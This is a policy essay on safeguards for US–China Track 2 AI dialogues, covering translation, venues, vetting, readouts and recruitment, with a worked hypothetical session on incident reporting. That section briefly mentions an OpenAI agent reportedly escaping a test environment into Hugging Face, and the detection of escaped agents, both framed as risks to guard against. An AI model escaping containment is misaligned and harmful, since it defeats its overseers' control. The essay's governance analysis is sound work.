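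Organizers also need to guard against mistranslation. Participants in the National Committee's dialogue pointed out that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security", and does not quite match what Americans mean by "AI security". A Chinese speaker who proposes cooperation on *anquan* might have censorship or hacking in mind as well as runaway AI. Guest and colleagues recommended translators who know the technical subject, and glossaries of difficult terms. The US National Academies and a group of Chinese scientists published such a glossary for nuclear security in 2008.

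A facilitator can also push the group toward a conclusion. The guide encourages facilitators to bring in research findings and policy ideas, and offers some of its own, including licenses for training the most powerful models. A group that hears only those ideas may later present them as the independent view of American and Chinese experts. Guest and colleagues address part of this problem by telling organizers to let participants shape the results. Organizers could also publish the background papers. After a July 2026 dialogue, the Forum for Cooperation on AI released the participants' briefing guide and an anonymized summary, as Tanner and colleagues show. That forum is not a channel between rivals, but such a channel could easily copy the practice.

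Clean devices protect against data theft. Many companies and universities lend travelers a phone or laptop that holds nothing sensitive and wipe it after the trip. The protection fails as soon as the traveler logs in to their normal email account. Guest and colleagues' recommendations don't cover devices, and organizers of AI dialogues seem to have published little about them.

Meeting in a third country makes it harder for either side's security services to search luggage, watch hotel rooms or stop someone from leaving. It also avoids the impression that one side summoned the other. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams met in Munich in February 2024 and in Dubai in November 2025. Brookings describes its venues as neutral countries, but Germany is an American ally, and American and Chinese intelligence officers can also travel to Dubai.

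IDAIS has been less strict. Its fifth meeting took place in London in 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Two of its five host cities are in China and the other three are in countries allied with the United States. Alternating between the two sides may be fair, but it means that each side's security services sometimes have the meeting on their own territory. Some Chinese venues also have political sponsors. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, held its 2025 forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China's premier gave the opening speech, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

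Participants from other countries can make a meeting feel less like a contest between two powers, but it is hard to choose a balanced group. Guest and colleagues found that, apart from the United States and China, India was the only one of the ten countries producing the most AI research that was not a clear American ally. Adding experts from Britain, Canada and Germany could leave the Chinese participants feeling outnumbered.

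All these protections are weakest outside the conference room. Kelly and colleagues wrote that some of the most substantive conversations of their trip took place in hallways, over meals and in side meetings. Guest and colleagues encouraged shared meals and excursions because they build trust. But no facilitator is listening to conversations over dinner, and a recruiter would also use dinner to start befriending a participant.

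### After the meeting

The Chatham House Rule protects speakers from embarrassment and probably makes them more candid, but it doesn't stop capability transfer. The rule allows an engineer who hears a useful training method to take it home and apply it, as long as she doesn't say who told her.

The rule can also make mixed signals worse. An official who hears that "a Chinese participant" favors a testing agreement needs to know whether this was a graduate student or an adviser to the State Council. Under a strict reading of the rule, an American participant can't tell them. Participants probably tell their governments anyway, but organizers should settle openly at the start whether this is allowed, so that nobody speaks wrongly believing their name will be kept private.

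Organizers differ widely in what they publish:

- IDAIS publishes a statement that participants draft and sign. The London statement warned that, within a year, people with little technical skill could gain some of the hacking abilities that only states have now.
- The National Committee holds its digital-economy talks off the record, then publishes agreed recommendations and both delegations' names.
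- Four meetings between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025 led to a summary of the main conclusions without participants' names, Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- After the Dubai meeting, CISS issued a short readout that named two of the more than 30 people present.

A readout reduces mixed signals only if it is accurate and both sides agree on it. The Dubai readout described Colin Kahl as a former deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-highest post. Kahl had held the lower post of undersecretary for policy, as he explained at a public event recorded by the Brookings Institution (2025). The error was probably innocent, but it made an unofficial visitor seem more important than he was.

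The two organizers also described their glossary differently. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) reported that the Chinese side had proposed 64 terms and the American side 42, "with 25 terms achieving joint interpretation". Brookings wrote that, for the first six terms, the teams had compared their governments' existing definitions rather than trying to agree on shared ones. "Joint interpretation" may mean only that both teams wrote about the same 25 terms. But a reader in Beijing could conclude that the two sides had agreed on what 25 military terms mean, while a reader in Washington would think they had set out their differences.

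American participants are known to debrief their government. One participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that former officials can see old colleagues and "basically debrief over a beer". This is quick and friendly but leaves no record of what the participant said or how certain they were. A short written note would be more reliable if it separated what someone said from what the listener took it to mean, and stated whether the speaker claimed any authority.

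Reporting suspicious approaches is the main protection after a meeting, when recruiters may start offering participants money for harmless reports. Americans with security clearances already have to report certain foreign contacts, but most AI researchers have no such duty and may not know whom to call. Participants who have already accepted a payment have the most to report, but they are also the most likely to have reason to keep quiet. Organizers could make reporting easier by naming a contact in advance and promising that anyone who reports an approach may still attend the next meeting. These steps are still only advice, and Guest and colleagues did not cover recruitment.

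### Where the safeguards conflict

The table below rates how well each safeguard protects against each of the three harms. The ratings are judgments based on how the safeguards work and on the cases above, since nobody has measured their effects.

| Safeguard | Leaks and recruitment | Influence operations | Mixed signals | Documented or advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral funding | Little effect | Helps | Little effect | Documented, with exceptions |
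| Vetting participants | Helps | Helps | Helps a little | Mostly advice |
| Screening the agenda | Helps | Little effect | Helps | Documented |
| Legal review | Helps | Helps a little | Helps a little | Advice |
| Employers' clearance | Helps | Can worsen | Can worsen | Mostly advice |
| Briefing and debriefing governments | Little effect | Can worsen | Helps | Documented for Americans |
| Personal-capacity statements | Little effect | Little effect | Helps | Documented |
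| Ban on technical specifics | Helps | Little effect | Little effect | Advice |
| Facilitation | Helps a little | Depends on the facilitator | Helps | Documented |
| Clean devices | Helps | Little effect | Little effect | Advice |
| Third-country venue | Helps | Helps a little | Little effect | Documented, with exceptions |
| Third-country participants | Little effect | Helps | Little effect | Documented |
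| Chatham House Rule | Little effect | Can worsen | Can worsen | Documented |
| Agreed public readout | Little effect | Helps | Helps | Documented |
| Reporting suspicious approaches | Helps | Helps a little | Little effect | Advice |

Secrecy causes the sharpest conflict. A Chinese scholar may criticize a government policy only if nobody will quote them, and an American may attend only if no newspaper will print the guest list. But outsiders who can't see who attended or who paid can't rule out an influence operation. Asilomar's organizers invited journalists, and Paul Berg, the main organizer, later thought this had kept people from dismissing it as "a secretive meeting of scientists". Guest and colleagues still thought that hiding who said what would do more good than harm at the kind of scientists' meeting they had in mind, partly because a good proposal can become controversial once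 people know whose it was. They were unsure whether organizers should also hide who attended, and expected the answer to vary by case.

Organizers can ease this conflict by publishing who paid, who chose the participants and what government posts the participants hold or have held, while keeping private who said what. The public needs the former but rarely the latter, and disclosing it reduces candor only a little. This does not work for participants who cannot safely be named. Guest and colleagues suggested naming only some participants and saying openly that others are missing, which is honest but invites speculation about the rest.

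Contact with governments creates a second conflict because it makes messages clearer but weakens independence. Tsinghua's CISS, which runs both the American and the European dialogues on the Chinese side, also does research for China's ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance. Its scholars can get ideas to officials quickly but have reason not to annoy them. The summary of the European dialogue recommended inviting representatives of defense and foreign-policy institutions as observers. That would turn a Track 2 meeting into something close to Track 1.5 and change how participants speak, since officials would be recording what they said.

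Giving both governments the same written account helps because officials on each side know what the other side has read, and neither delegation can exaggerate a remark in it without the other noticing. An American participant can still tell the State Department more in private, and a Chinese participant will probably have to tell Beijing more.

When a guest has links to a state, disclosure is usually better than exclusion, because listeners who know that a guest advises a ministry can allow for it. Excluding all such guests would make a meeting look less compromised, but the meeting would achieve much less. The rule would exclude most of the Chinese experts who advise their government and, if applied evenly, Blair, Kahl and Kelly too. The remaining guests could speak freely, but few officials would be interested in what they said. Organizers should still exclude anyone who refuses to tell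 the other participants who employs them.

### A session on reporting serious AI incidents

Suppose an American university and a Chinese one plan a two-day Track 2 session on what their countries should tell each other after a serious AI incident. The session is hypothetical, but both sides do want to discuss the subject. The IDAIS statement from Venice, printed in Noema, called for incident reporting and contingency plans. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, argued for better communication about major incidents because one side may mistake a malfunction for an attack. MATS, a research training program, lists reporting standards and joint investigation procedures among possible projects on its *Safe AI Forum* page.

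The organizers keep the session's scope narrow. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommended the same for official talks, citing the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They concluded that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them.

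Two foundations pay, and the organizers publish the amounts. They invite ten people from each country and four from Singapore and Switzerland, and meet in Singapore. The guests include former officials, specialists in responding to cyberattacks and one engineer from an AI company. The first draft of the agenda has six items, which the organizers change as follows:

1. What counts as a serious incident? They keep this, using only published examples.
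2. What should a first warning contain? They keep this too. The group may discuss the time of the incident, the kind of system involved, whether the danger is continuing and whom to call.
3. What incidents has your company not made public? They cut this, because an honest answer could reveal both a capability and a weakness.
4. How quickly can your monitoring detect an AI agent that has escaped? They cut this as well, because the answer would tell an attacker how long they have.
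5. How should the two countries investigate an incident together? They limit this to general principles.
6. What reporting deadline would your government accept? They replace this with a comparison of the advantages of one day and one week, since the original question invites guests to bargain for their governments.

The organizers choose as their main example the July 2026 incident in which AI from OpenAI that was supposed to be confined to a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A Chinese-language commentary from Tsinghua CISS has already used the case to argue for cooperation, citing reports that an OpenAI agent had escaped and that an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI had helped contain it. The organizers send everyone the same summary of public facts beforehand so that the group doesn't spend its first morning arguing about what happened.

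A lawyer finds that one Chinese guest works for an organization on the Entity List. He may attend, but the Americans must not share unpublished technology with him. An engineer's employer approves her two pages of remarks and lends her a clean laptop. Each delegation tells its own government about the meeting and lets the other delegation know it has done so.

An American official asks the former officials to mention a one-day deadline and see how the Chinese react. The organizers could refuse, which would protect the session's independence but waste a useful opportunity. They decide to let participants raise the idea if they say an official asked them to. The official, who wanted to be able to deny the request, withdraws it. The session loses a chance to contribute to diplomacy, but its Chinese guests can trust what they are told about who is speaking for whom.

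On the first afternoon, a Chinese participant asks the engineer how her company would notice an escape. The facilitator interrupts and moves the group back to what a warning should contain. She has told everyone that she will interrupt at random to check whether a discussion is still on topic, so this interruption reveals less than it otherwise would. Later, a retired American official says Washington could accept a week. The facilitator asks whether this is a guess, and the note-taker records it as one.

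The hardest discussion is about investigations. A former official in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that neither country would let the other's government investigate an accident involving its military. The official wanted standards that would still assure the other side that investigators had found the cause and that nobody would use the system again until it was fixed. The invented group agrees that the country where the incident began should publish a short account of the cause and the repair, but it doesn't agree on who should check that account.

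Before leaving, the participants approve a two-page readout in English and Chinese. It contains a proposed form for the first warning, the arguments for each deadline and the disagreement about outside checks. It names the funders and every participant who agrees to be named, lists those participants' present and past government posts, and gives the number who declined. It leaves out who made which argument. Both governments receive the same four-page memo, which adds how widely each view was held and a statement that no participant spoke for a government.

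Three weeks later, an unknown consulting firm offers the engineer $1,500 for a short paper on "industry attitudes to incident reporting". She forwards the message to her company's security office and to the organizers, who warn the other guests without naming her. The offer may be genuine, but the warning takes little effort and may make another guest who received the same offer more cautious.

### What no safeguard catches

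These precautions would not stop a guest who was already working for a state. Vetting might catch a careless agent, but a careful one would look like an ideal participant, with a real job, a good publication record and excellent manners. They could follow every rule and still write a full report for an intelligence service afterwards.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much vetting might help. Suppose each of the 24 guests in Singapore had a 3% chance of secretly working for an intelligence service of any country. The chance that at least one of them did would be 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. If vetting halved the risk for each guest, that chance would fall to about 30%. Organizers who want to be nearly certain that no agent is present would have to keep meetings very small or not hold them at all.

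Organizers can plan as though an agent will attend. An agent at the Singapore meeting would learn the proposed form and the arguments about deadlines, which are both in the public readout, as well as the temperaments of 23 other people. Knowing those temperaments would help an intelligence recruiter, and no rule about agendas or devices can keep a guest from noticing that a colleague drinks too much or resents an employer.

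An agent could also try to shape the outcome, perhaps by praising weak rules as realistic or by drafting a sentence that suits one government. Other participants can challenge the argument on its merits even if they don't know who is behind it. This safeguard depends on participants who understand the subject well enough to object, including some whose close work with advanced AI gives them information they must not disclose.
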